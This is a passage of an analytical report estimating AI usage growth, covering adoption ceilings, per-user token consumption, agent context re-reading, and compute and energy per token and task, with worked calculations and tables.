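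In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI adoption among firms with 250 or more employees appeared to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, using data collected after the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use. About 30% of these large firms used AI in February 2026, and 40.7% did in October. The change of question prevents a direct comparison with 2025, but a rise of about 10 points in eight months suggests that large firms had not been turning away from AI.

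The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or the people who work in them. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI, but these firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The rate also varies by sector. In spring 2026 it was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, the U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

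*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. This is far higher than the Census figure, but the countries, the questions and probably the sizes of the firms differ between the two surveys. The gap matters for forecasts because the number of firms using AI can grow fourfold at most if 25% use it now, but by less than half if 69% do. Neither figure measures how heavily a firm uses AI.

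### How high is the ceiling?

Almost everybody who uses a chatbot directly needs an internet connection. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, are online in 2026. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* puts the number at 6.15 billion in October 2026 and notes that late reporting makes recent growth look slower than it is. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users could therefore grow about fivefold before everyone online used it. Leaving out mainland China, which has more than a billion internet users, lowers the maximum to about 4.4-fold. Chatbots as a whole have less room to grow. If the three largest Western services already reach between 1.2 and 3.2 billion people, the total number of users can grow two- to fivefold, and less once Chinese users are added to the current total.

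The number of people online, which limits the number of users, rises slowly. ITU estimates that 6.1 billion people were online in 2025, very roughly 200 million more than a year earlier. That is half as many people as ChatGPT gained in a year. If ChatGPT kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would reach everyone now online by late 2030, so its growth rate has to fall well before then.

Forecasters often describe this kind of slowdown with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

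N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when N reaches half of K. N grows almost exponentially while it is small. The growth rate falls as fewer people are left to recruit, and it approaches zero as N approaches K.

If the number of users N follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, 1/N falls towards 1/K, and each year's fall is a fixed fraction of the previous year's. Three counts at equal intervals are therefore enough to calculate K. The calculation for ChatGPT, with users in billions, is as follows.

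1. The counts for October 2024, 2025 and 2026 are 0.25, 0.8 and 1.2, so 1/N is 4, 1.25 and 0.833.
2. It falls by 2.75 in the first year and 0.417 in the second, and 0.417 / 2.75 = 0.152.
3. If each later fall is 0.152 times the one before, all the future falls add up to 0.417 × 0.152 / (1 − 0.152) = 0.074.
4. The limit of 1/N is then 0.833 − 0.074 = 0.759, which makes K about 1.32 billion.

This calculation implies that ChatGPT has almost finished growing, but the result is very sensitive to the dates used. The August counts of 200 million in 2024, 700 million in 2025 (from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*) and 1 billion in 2026 give a ceiling of 1.06 billion, which ChatGPT passed within about two months. With data only up to October 2025, the method gives no ceiling, because growth had been speeding up until then.

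A forecaster can instead assume a ceiling and draw the curve through the last two October counts:

| Assumed ceiling | Weekly users, October 2027 | Weekly users, October 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 billion | 1.30 billion | 1.32 billion |
| 3 billion | 1.65 billion | 2.65 billion |
| 6.3 billion (everyone now online) | 1.74 billion | 3.89 billion |

The two higher ceilings fit past user numbers badly. Their curves put ChatGPT at about 500 million users in October 2024, twice the true number. They could still be right, because a new feature or a cheaper plan can restart growth, as may have happened in autumn 2026. The choice of ceiling makes a moderate difference to forecast growth over the next year, which ranges from about 1.1-fold to 1.45-fold. By 2030 the highest forecast is three times the lowest.

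Internet use has not followed a simple logistic curve, even though its ceiling is fairly clear. According to the ITU data in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), the share of people online passed 25% in 2009, 50% in 2019 and 75% in 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% takes as long to go from 25% to 50% as from 50% to 75%, but the first step took ten years and the second took seven. A forecaster using that curve in 2019 would have predicted 75% in 2029, about three years too late.

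Use per person has no comparable limit. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who regularly used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The number of users can also grow much more for heavy kinds of use than for chat. In early 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had just over 2 million weekly users, about one for every 450 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users had taken up an agent of this kind, the number of agent users would have grown 45-fold without anyone new coming online.

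## How much does each user consume, and why is it rising?

Most people who use AI chat with it, and the fullest public record of how much they chat comes from ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts messages on ChatGPT's individual plans from the launch in November 2022 onwards. In June 2024, people sent 451 million messages a day. That is about 16 per user per week based on the 200 million weekly users ChatGPT had that August, or slightly more if it had fewer users in June. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Messages per user therefore grew about 1.6-fold in a year.

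The average understates how much established users increased their use. People who signed up early send more messages than people who signed up late, so the 500 million newcomers pulled the average down. Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, grouped users by the quarter in which they signed up and found that daily messages per weekly active user rose over time in every group. They attribute this to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

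Dividing by active users can exaggerate a rise in use per person, because people who lose interest drop out of the count and the average goes up even if nobody sends more messages. The total number of messages from ChatGPT's earliest users avoids this problem, because nobody new can join that group. That total fell somewhat during 2023, began growing again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025, so some of these people must have been using ChatGPT more than before.

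Newer users follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled one in a thousand accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures cover only accounts opened by the end of November, because later ones were not yet six months old when the data ended. The count of task types is also cumulative, so it can only rise.

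Universities that buy ChatGPT for their students and staff report heavier use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* cites averages of 34 messages a week at Virginia Tech and about 49 interactions per active user at Cedarville University. Since 49 a week is only seven a day, growth in the number of messages cannot raise compute per person by more than a few times.

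Message counts also leave out much of the heaviest use. The share of ChatGPT messages that ask for technical help fell from 12% in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes the Codex coding agent and the company's business and education plans, and warns that its data understate use at work. Images and text also require different amounts of computation, and the share of messages involving images and other media rose from 2% in July 2024 to 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

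### Why each task takes more tokens

A single request can use anywhere from a few hundred tokens to several million. Tokens per request have risen because models write out reasoning that users don't see, requests carry more text, and agents reread the same text at every step.

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning uses output tokens, as the answer does, but the user usually sees only a summary of it or nothing. A 300-token reply with 4,700 tokens of reasoning uses 5,000 output tokens, about 17 times as many as the reply alone. The Microsoft researchers assumed the same gap between ordinary and long queries in their energy simulation. Users can often choose how long a model may reason. Providers also set defaults, and changing a default can multiply tokens per task even if people ask the same questions.

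Inputs have grown too. People paste in contracts and reports, and chatbots add web pages they have looked up. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic. Andreessen Horowitz's *State of AI* reports that prompts were getting longer, sessions had more turns, and models with reasoning and tool use were gaining share. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes from the OpenRouter data an average of about 6,000 input tokens (about 4,500 words) and 800 output tokens per request. Coding agents' requests average about 25,000 input tokens.

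### How an agent's input grows

An agent works in steps. At each step the model decides what to do, uses a tool (to open a file or run a test, for example) and receives the result. To choose the next step it needs the original instructions and the record of everything so far, so the software sends all of it again.

Suppose that the instructions and background take 10,000 tokens and that each step adds 2,000. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 14,000 at the third. Over n steps it reads

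total input = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1) / 2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number and is larger from about the eleventh step.

| Steps | Total tokens read | Different tokens among them | Share that is re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | 85% |
| 20 | 580,000 | 48,000 | 92% |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 88,000 | 96% |
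| 80 | 7,120,000 | 168,000 | 98% |

Going from 40 steps to 80 doubles the amount of new text but multiplies the total by 3.6. For longer tasks, the increase in the total with each doubling of the steps approaches fourfold.

Providers keep the results of processing earlier text in a cache, so re-reading that text takes much less compute than reading it afresh. Cache records therefore show how much an agent re-reads. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, called the model 42 times. The session read 891,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 76,000 to it, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. If those 76,000 tokens had accumulated evenly over the 42 calls, the square term would predict about 1.6 million tokens of re-reading, nearly twice the actual amount. Perhaps most of the text arrived late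 in the session, or the agent handed parts of the job to helpers with shorter histories.

An agent's total input cannot follow this curve indefinitely, because models accept a limited amount of input at once, up to a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many agents replace the old record with a short summary well before that limit, and from then on their total input grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Dividing the work between agents also saves tokens. In the example, two agents that take 20 steps each read 1.16 million tokens in total, while one agent that takes 40 steps reads 1.96 million.

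*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of coding agents, found that agent tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or reasoning about code, and that input accounted for most of the cost. The ratio is similar in the invented example, where a 40-step task reads almost 1,000 times as many tokens as there are in a short 2,000-token exchange.

The same study found that two runs of one agent task could differ 30-fold in total tokens, and the runs that used more tokens were not more accurate. On identical tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predicted its token use. A firm that switches models can therefore add more than a million tokens per task while the same people do the same work, so growth in tokens per task is not a reliable measure of growth in useful work.

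### People and agents on OpenRouter

OpenRouter has published one of the few direct comparisons between people's and agents' use. In August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the platform and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These are daily amounts, since the chart plots seven-day averages, and they fit the platform's volume of about 250 trillion tokens a month reported in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Agents overtook people in February, and by August their use had grown 14-fold while people's had grown 2.8-fold, so both groups must have started from about half a trillion tokens a day.

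More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache, about the table's share for a ten-step task. A call-centre consultancy cited by Tom's Hardware found that 96% of the input to its own Claude Code agents in September was old conversation, which matches the table's share for 40 steps. Without cached tokens, OpenRouter's agents used at most 1.1 trillion tokens a day, less than people's total of 1.4 trillion. The agents' fivefold lead therefore comes mostly from re-reading, though people may still have used fewer fresh tokens than agents, because an unknown part of their total also came from the cache. According to a16z, which has invested in OpenRouter, cached tokens also account for nearly all of the relative growth.

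The split between agents and people depends on how OpenRouter sorts API keys (the codes that identify a customer's program). It labels each key agentic, mixed or human using a score that combines seven signals, including how often requests use tools, how many turns conversations have and how long the gaps between requests last. The mixed category grew 4.7-fold between February and August, and the agents' lead would change if OpenRouter could divide that traffic between people and agents. The totals can also shift suddenly because OpenRouter sorts whole keys. If a developer adds an agent to a chat program, all the tokens under that key may move to another category, including those that people still use for chat.

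OpenRouter also handles only roughly 1% of global inference, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, which draws on an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer. Most of its customers are developers. Its data leave out conversations in ChatGPT's own app, which makes agents look more dominant than they are, and coding sessions that people run on an Anthropic or OpenAI subscription, which has the opposite effect. Agent use also dipped in April and July. The data are good evidence that agents' token use grew faster than people's in 2026, but they give little idea of the ratio between the two worldwide.

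### Heavy use at work

Employees at some companies use far more tokens than chat could produce. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or 23.5 million a day. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token and estimates that each employee used about a million output tokens a day.

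A ChatGPT user who sends 26 messages a week would use about 33,000 tokens a day if each message took 9,000 tokens, which is what Epoch AI assumes for a general request to a model. The average Meta employee used about 700 times as many. That average covers the whole workforce, including people who may hardly use AI, so the heaviest users must be well above it. It may also include automated systems that no particular employee runs.

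Epoch AI also cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's API prices, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens and 125 million input tokens, if 80% of the input is cached. It buys five times as many tokens from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model. The $300 is a limit, and the reports don't give the number of engineers who reach it. An engineer who reached it on 250 working days would spend $75,000 a year. The size of the limit suggests Apple expects some engineers to use several times as many tokens as the average Meta employee.

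### How uneven is use?

Few firms spend this much. An a16z chart, reproduced by the software company Akka, shows business spending on AI using data from the payments company Ramp. It includes subscriptions, coding agents, API access and rented chips. In July 2026 the median was about $12 per employee per month, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. The top 10% of spenders paid about $660 and the top 1% about $7,500. In January 2024 the median was about $3 and the top 1% paid about $1,000, so the top 1% went from roughly 330 times the median to more than 600 times. Spending is only a rough guide to tokens, because prices differ between models and a subscription costs the same however much it is used.

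The energy used per request also varies widely. *Typical-query energy figures* modelled AI use at Australian universities with six kinds of request, from short chats to deep problem solving. The 10% of requests that took the most energy accounted for 58% of the total, and the top 1% accounted for 23%. On average, a request in the top 10% took about 12 times as much energy as one in the other 90%.

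These figures are modelled because the universities cannot meter their providers' servers, and they depend on an assumed mix of requests, described in the study as illustrative. The model also caps each request at 128,000 tokens of input and output combined. A coding agent's history can grow longer than that, so the heaviest real requests may matter even more.

The study also estimates how many times a model runs per user message. The ratio is 1.13 at the use observed in 2026, because a few messages start an agent that calls the model several more times. It is 1.38 at a university that provides licences and training, and 2.17 in a 2030 scenario with many agents. Agents' share of the electricity rises from 8% now to 78% in that scenario, although model calls per message only about double. Agent calls carry long inputs, and processing this added text uses about 43% of the electricity in 2030.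 A university that estimated its consumption by multiplying its number of messages by the energy of a typical message would miss about 70% of the total now and 93% in the 2030 scenario.

### Use that nobody asked for

A growing share of AI use happens without users asking for it, as when a search engine shows an AI-written summary above its results. Epoch AI thinks these summaries probably make Google the world's largest producer of tokens.

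For this kind of use, the company that owns the product decides the number of tasks per user. Suppose a search engine handles 10 billion searches a day and writes a 1,000-token summary for one in ten of them. The summaries use a trillion tokens a day. If the company decides to show them on one search in five, its consumption doubles immediately, even though people search as much as before. It could cut consumption just as quickly by shortening the summaries or showing fewer. Searchers don't pay for summaries, so a lower token price affects this use only through the company's decision.

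Similarly, code editors suggest the next lines as a programmer types, and each suggestion can require a run of the model whether or not the programmer accepts it. The university study counts automatic code completions and AI features inside other programs separately from messages, because a record of what people typed would not include them.

### When one person runs many agents

People who chat with AI can only use as much as they have time to write and read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the average Meta employee's AI tools generated about a million tokens a day, about six times that amount, and processed more than 20 million tokens of input. Most of this text passed between models and software without anyone reading it.

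Agents also need less attention than they used to. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and finds that these stretches are getting longer. The measure is imperfect, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner. But the longer an agent can work alone, the more agents one person can supervise. An engineer who has to check each agent every five minutes can manage a few at a time, but could run dozens if each needed checking only once an hour, and leave some working overnight.

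When users run agents, tasks per user equals agents per user times tasks per agent. If an engineer goes from one agent to 20 and each does as much as before, compute rises 20-fold while the number of users stays at one. Once programs start agents on a schedule, or agents start other agents, average compute per person doesn't describe anyone's behaviour. In a firm that works this way, the budget, the supply of chips and the amount of work worth handing over limit consumption much more than the number of employees does.

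Counting agents instead of people only partly solves the problem. A coding task may involve one agent or a lead agent with ten helpers, and one company may count the lead and its helpers as one agent while another counts eleven. Agents also differ in how long they run and how much they re-read. It is easier to compare firms by tasks completed, hours of agent work and tokens, with cached tokens listed separately, than by the number of agents or the people who started them.

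## How much compute does each token or task take?

Two answers of the same length can take very different amounts of compute. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token. A model also needs more chip time to answer after reading a long report than after reading a single question. Chip time also depends on how many other requests the chips are handling at that moment.

Arithmetic is the easiest part to estimate, because a model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. *Position* (2026) gives about 2 billion FLOP per token for a model with a billion weights and about 800 billion for one with 405 billion. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights but uses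 about 32 billion per token, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP instead of 2 trillion.

The model also has to relate each token to the text before it, for example to work out whom "she" refers to. This step, called attention, takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from its memory before it can calculate with them. It can fetch some weights while calculating with others, so a request takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs.

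The model first processes the whole input together, in a stage called prefill. It fetches the weights once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In the next stage, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. It fetches the weights again for every token and does little arithmetic with them each time, so the processors spend much of this stage waiting for memory.

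Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between reading input and writing output in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*. They used an Nvidia H200, a relative of the H100 with faster memory, and gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, four 2,048-token inputs at once. When each answer was a single token, nearly all the work was reading, and the chip was busy 98% of the time and drew about 560 watts. With 128-token answers, it was busy 57% of the time and drew about 270 watts.

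Providers use chips more efficiently by processing many requests in a batch. The chip fetches the weights once per step and uses them to compute every request's next token. In the same tests, increasing the batch from one request to 16 cut the energy per output token 11-fold for a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that read 512 tokens and wrote 512. With 4,096 input tokens, it fell only 3.7-fold. Batching helps less when the texts are long because requests share the weights but not the texts.

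Caching reduces the compute agents need to re-read text, and it also saves compute within a single answer. The model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and reuses them for each new token instead of processing the whole text again. The analyst Simon Couch's estimates, collected in *TokWatt*, are 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million fresh input tokens and 39 per million cached input tokens. On these figures, an output token takes 50 times as much energy as a cached input token.

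Another technique, speculative decoding, reduces how often the chip has to fetch the weights while writing. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple writing speed for a given batch. They don't speed up reading, so the number of answers a chip can produce rises only 1.6- to 2-fold.

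### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6. In its main example, each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of requests in a batch.

1. Reading 8,000 tokens takes about 1 millisecond (ms) of arithmetic per request, or 1B ms for the batch. The weights account for about 0.7 ms of this (8,000 tokens at 64 billion FLOP each, on a rack rated at 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second) and attention for the rest.
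2. The trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.87 ms to fetch them. It fetches them once to read the inputs and 1,000 times to write the answers, which comes to about 869 ms whatever the batch size.
3. At every writing step the rack also has to look up the stored results for each request, about 280 megabytes on average. Over 1,000 steps this adds about 0.5 ms per request, or 0.5B ms for the batch.
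4. The arithmetic for writing takes another 0.5 ms per request, or 0.5B ms.

Arithmetic therefore takes 1.5B ms in total, and fetching from memory takes 869 + 0.5B ms. The rack doesn't have to finish one before starting the other. While it waits for memory to write one batch's answers, it can do the arithmetic for reading the next batch's inputs. The time per batch is then the larger of the two totals:

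cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) ms

The two are equal when B is 869. The table follows from the formula.

| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic | Memory | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 450 ms | 1,019 ms | 294,000 | 980 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 330 |

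Increasing a batch from 100 requests to 869 cuts the compute per token to a sixth. Beyond 869, extra requests only slow everyone down. A provider with few users therefore uses more compute per token than one with many, and it can serve more users with almost no extra chips until its batches are full.

Epoch AI's article gives two different times for the arithmetic in writing an answer. Its text gives 0.3B ms "for each decoding step", but that is the time for a complete 1,000-token answer, and a single step takes about a thousandth of it. Its formula uses 0.5B, as in the list above. With 0.3B, the two totals would meet at about 1,090 requests, and the rack could produce at most 770,000 tokens per second instead of 667,000.

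Chips also run below their rated speeds. With speculative decoding and more detailed attention costs included, Epoch AI estimates 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. It then compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The predictions fit best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. These assumptions lower the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second. That is roughly 65% of the uncalibrated figure, as expected when arithmetic speed is the limit. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

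### Why long inputs cost so much

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer inputs and scaled it up to all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The first two columns of the table show its results, and the other two are derived from them.

| Input tokens per request | World output tokens per second | Chip time per output token | All tokens processed per second |
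|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.3 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40 | 65 billion |

Making the input 16 times as long raises the chip time per output token 40-fold. If every token took the same chip time, the increase would be about 14-fold, because the rack processes 129,000 tokens per answer instead of 9,000. Most of the remaining 2.8-fold increase comes from attention, since the model has to relate each token to a longer text. Longer inputs also make arithmetic the limit at a smaller batch size, which is 130 requests for 25,000 input tokens.

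Benchmarks show a similar pattern. In tests listed by Oviedo and colleagues, eight H100s running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, produced 3,662 tokens per second when each request had 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. With 20,000 input tokens and the same number of output tokens, they produced 370 per second, about a tenth as many.

These estimates and tests probably overstate how much compute agents use, because agents take most of their input from a cache. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so its estimate assumes the model processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. A cache avoids most of that arithmetic, but the chip still has to look up the stored results each time it generates a token.

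Longer answers can reduce the energy used per output token. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a batch of 16 inputs, each 4,096 tokens long. Energy per output token fell from 7.5 joules with 10-token answers to 0.7 joules with 512-token answers, because the energy used to read the inputs was spread over more tokens. Total energy for the batch still rose fivefold. A forecaster who expects answers to get longer and holds compute per output token constant could therefore overestimate growth. But energy per output token rises again for very long answers, because the stored results keep growing. Llama-3.1-8B used 0.55 joules per output token for 128-token answers to 512-token inputs and 2.4 joules for 8,192-token answers. These tests used small models on a single chip with at most 16 requests, so the sizes of these effects may be very different in a commercial service.

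### Energy per task

Providers rarely disclose how much chip time a request takes, so researchers usually estimate its electricity use instead. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) had access to Google's own machines. They recorded the power used by those serving the Gemini app, including machines on standby, and added the data centre's overhead for cooling and power conversion. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). AI chips accounted for 58% of this, the computers that control them for 24%, and standby machines and overhead for the other 18%, according to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

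Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 Wh. Estimates for the same prompts can therefore differ more than twofold, depending on what they count.

Abderaouf Bahi's *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates from 13 sources, tries to correct for this. It converts the estimates to a common boundary that includes the chips, the computers around them and the building's overhead, but not standby machines. If a source counted only the chips, Bahi multiplies its figure by 1.72, the ratio of Google's total to the chips' share of it. If a source counted the computers but not the building, he multiplies by 1.13. Most estimates need no correction. He then takes the median for each kind of task.

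| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task for an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

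The corrections are imperfect. Multiplying Google's chip-only figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of its broader figure of 0.24 Wh, partly because Google took the chip-only measurement from unusually busy machines in its most efficient data centres. But changing the corrections moves no main figure in the table by more than 12%, a much smaller effect than that of disagreement between the sources.

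The energy figure for a short chat answer is the most reliable. Five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots, including Google's measurement and a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from one modelling study, so they share its assumptions.

The evidence on agents is much thinner and comes from two people, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who estimated energy use from logs of their own coding agents. Their estimates for one session are 41 and 600 Wh. Neither could measure the energy used to read cached tokens, which no provider discloses. Hausfather used a range of 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input.

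The energy used by the 40-step agent in the earlier example depends heavily on how much each cached token takes. The agent reads 1.96 million tokens, of which 88,000 are new. If it also writes 500 tokens per step, Couch's figures, which put the energy for a cached token at 10% of that for a fresh one, give 34 Wh for new input, 73 Wh for cached input and 39 Wh for output, or 146 Wh in total. The total would be 81 Wh if cached tokens took 1% as much energy as fresh ones, and 256 Wh if they took 25%. Without a cache, the input alone would take 764 Wh.

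Dividing a task's energy use by the power capacity per chip gives an estimate of its chip time. OpenAI had about 1,100 watts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, a short chat answer takes about one second of an H100's time, an answer with reasoning takes about 15 seconds, and an agent task takes about 8 minutes.

### From one person to a billion

A billion people who each use 24 Wh a day use 24 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of one gigawatt. So dividing one person's daily watt-hours by 24 gives the average power, in gigawatts, for a billion such people. Bahi applies this rule to several invented patterns of daily use.

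| Daily use per person | Energy per person (Wh) | Average power for a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers, 3 with reasoning | 21 | 0.9 GW |
| 30 short answers, 10 with reasoning, 5 long documents | 72 | 3 GW |
| 20 short answers, 3 with reasoning, 1 long document, 2 images, 1 agent task | 176 | 7.3 GW |
| 20 short answers, 20 images, 2 videos | 279 | 12 GW |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 GW |

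In the third row, the single agent task accounts for 85% of the energy. The 63 gigawatts in the last row are close to the average power that the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. A billion people won't each hand ten tasks a day to coding agents any time soon, and Bahi doesn't present these patterns as forecasts. The estimates are also very uncertain, ranging from about 25 to 122 gigawatts for the last row and from 0.3 to 5 gigawatts for the first.

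ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. At 0.34 Wh each, those messages would have drawn an average of about 36 megawatts, or 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of that year. Many messages must have used more energy than that, since some involved reasoning or images, but ordinary chat can still account for only a small part of OpenAI's need for chips.

### How fast is compute per task falling?

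In the best-known estimate of efficiency gains, Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to fuller use of its machines, according to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. Multiplied together, these give a 32-fold reduction, which is almost all of the fall.

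The 33-fold drop is not a reliable guide to how fast compute per token falls each year. It implies that the median prompt took about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice a widely cited estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT in 2023, which Oviedo and colleagues consider too high for a large commercial service. Gemini may therefore have been unusually inefficient at the start. The "better models" may also include smaller models that took over work from larger ones. If a smaller model answers just as well, the saving is real, but it doesn't reduce the compute the larger model needs. Google has not explained which models it compared.

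Chips improve much more slowly. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reports that Google's seventh-generation TPU, launched in 2025, is nearly 30 times as energy-efficient as its first cloud TPU from 2018. That is an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. Google has little left to gain from better buildings, because its data centres use only 9% more electricity than the machines inside them.

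The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Google's figure covers text prompts only, and prompts that produce images or video or analyse large amounts of data take considerably more, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's power drain* (2025). Suppose every request takes 7.9 Wh in the first year. A year later, 95% of requests take 0.24 Wh, and the other 5% are agent tasks that take 150 Wh. The median has fallen 33-fold, but the mean is 7.7 Wh, so the same number of requests uses almost as much energy in total. Google has not published the mean. It compared its median with earlier estimates by Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who objected that theirs were averages. In November 2026, TechRadar was still using the May 2025 measurement and noted that no independent party had verified it.

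Google's total electricity use rose by 27% in 2024 and by 37% in 2025, according to Clubic. The total covers everything that Google runs, so it could rise even though the electricity used by a typical prompt fell sharply.

Other evidence suggests that large savings are still possible. In a standard benchmark, Nvidia's B200 chip ran Llama 3.1 405B 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast per chip as the previous-generation H100, though it also draws more power. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per output token than the H100 on ordinary models, although both chips are from the same generation. The H200's faster memory probably helped, but the test machines also differed in other ways.

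Oviedo and colleagues estimate that changes already in use or close to it could reduce the energy of a query 8- to 20-fold. Better chips and data centres would roughly halve the median of 0.31 Wh, better serving software would cut it to about a third, and better models to about a quarter. The combined estimate assumes that these savings largely multiply and that smaller or simplified models stay good enough. In their scenario of a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, a smaller saving of 1.5- to 3-fold would cut daily energy from 1.7 to 0.8 gigawatt-hours. That is about what a billion short queries take today, so the longer queries would offset the whole gain.

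### What 10% more requests would cost

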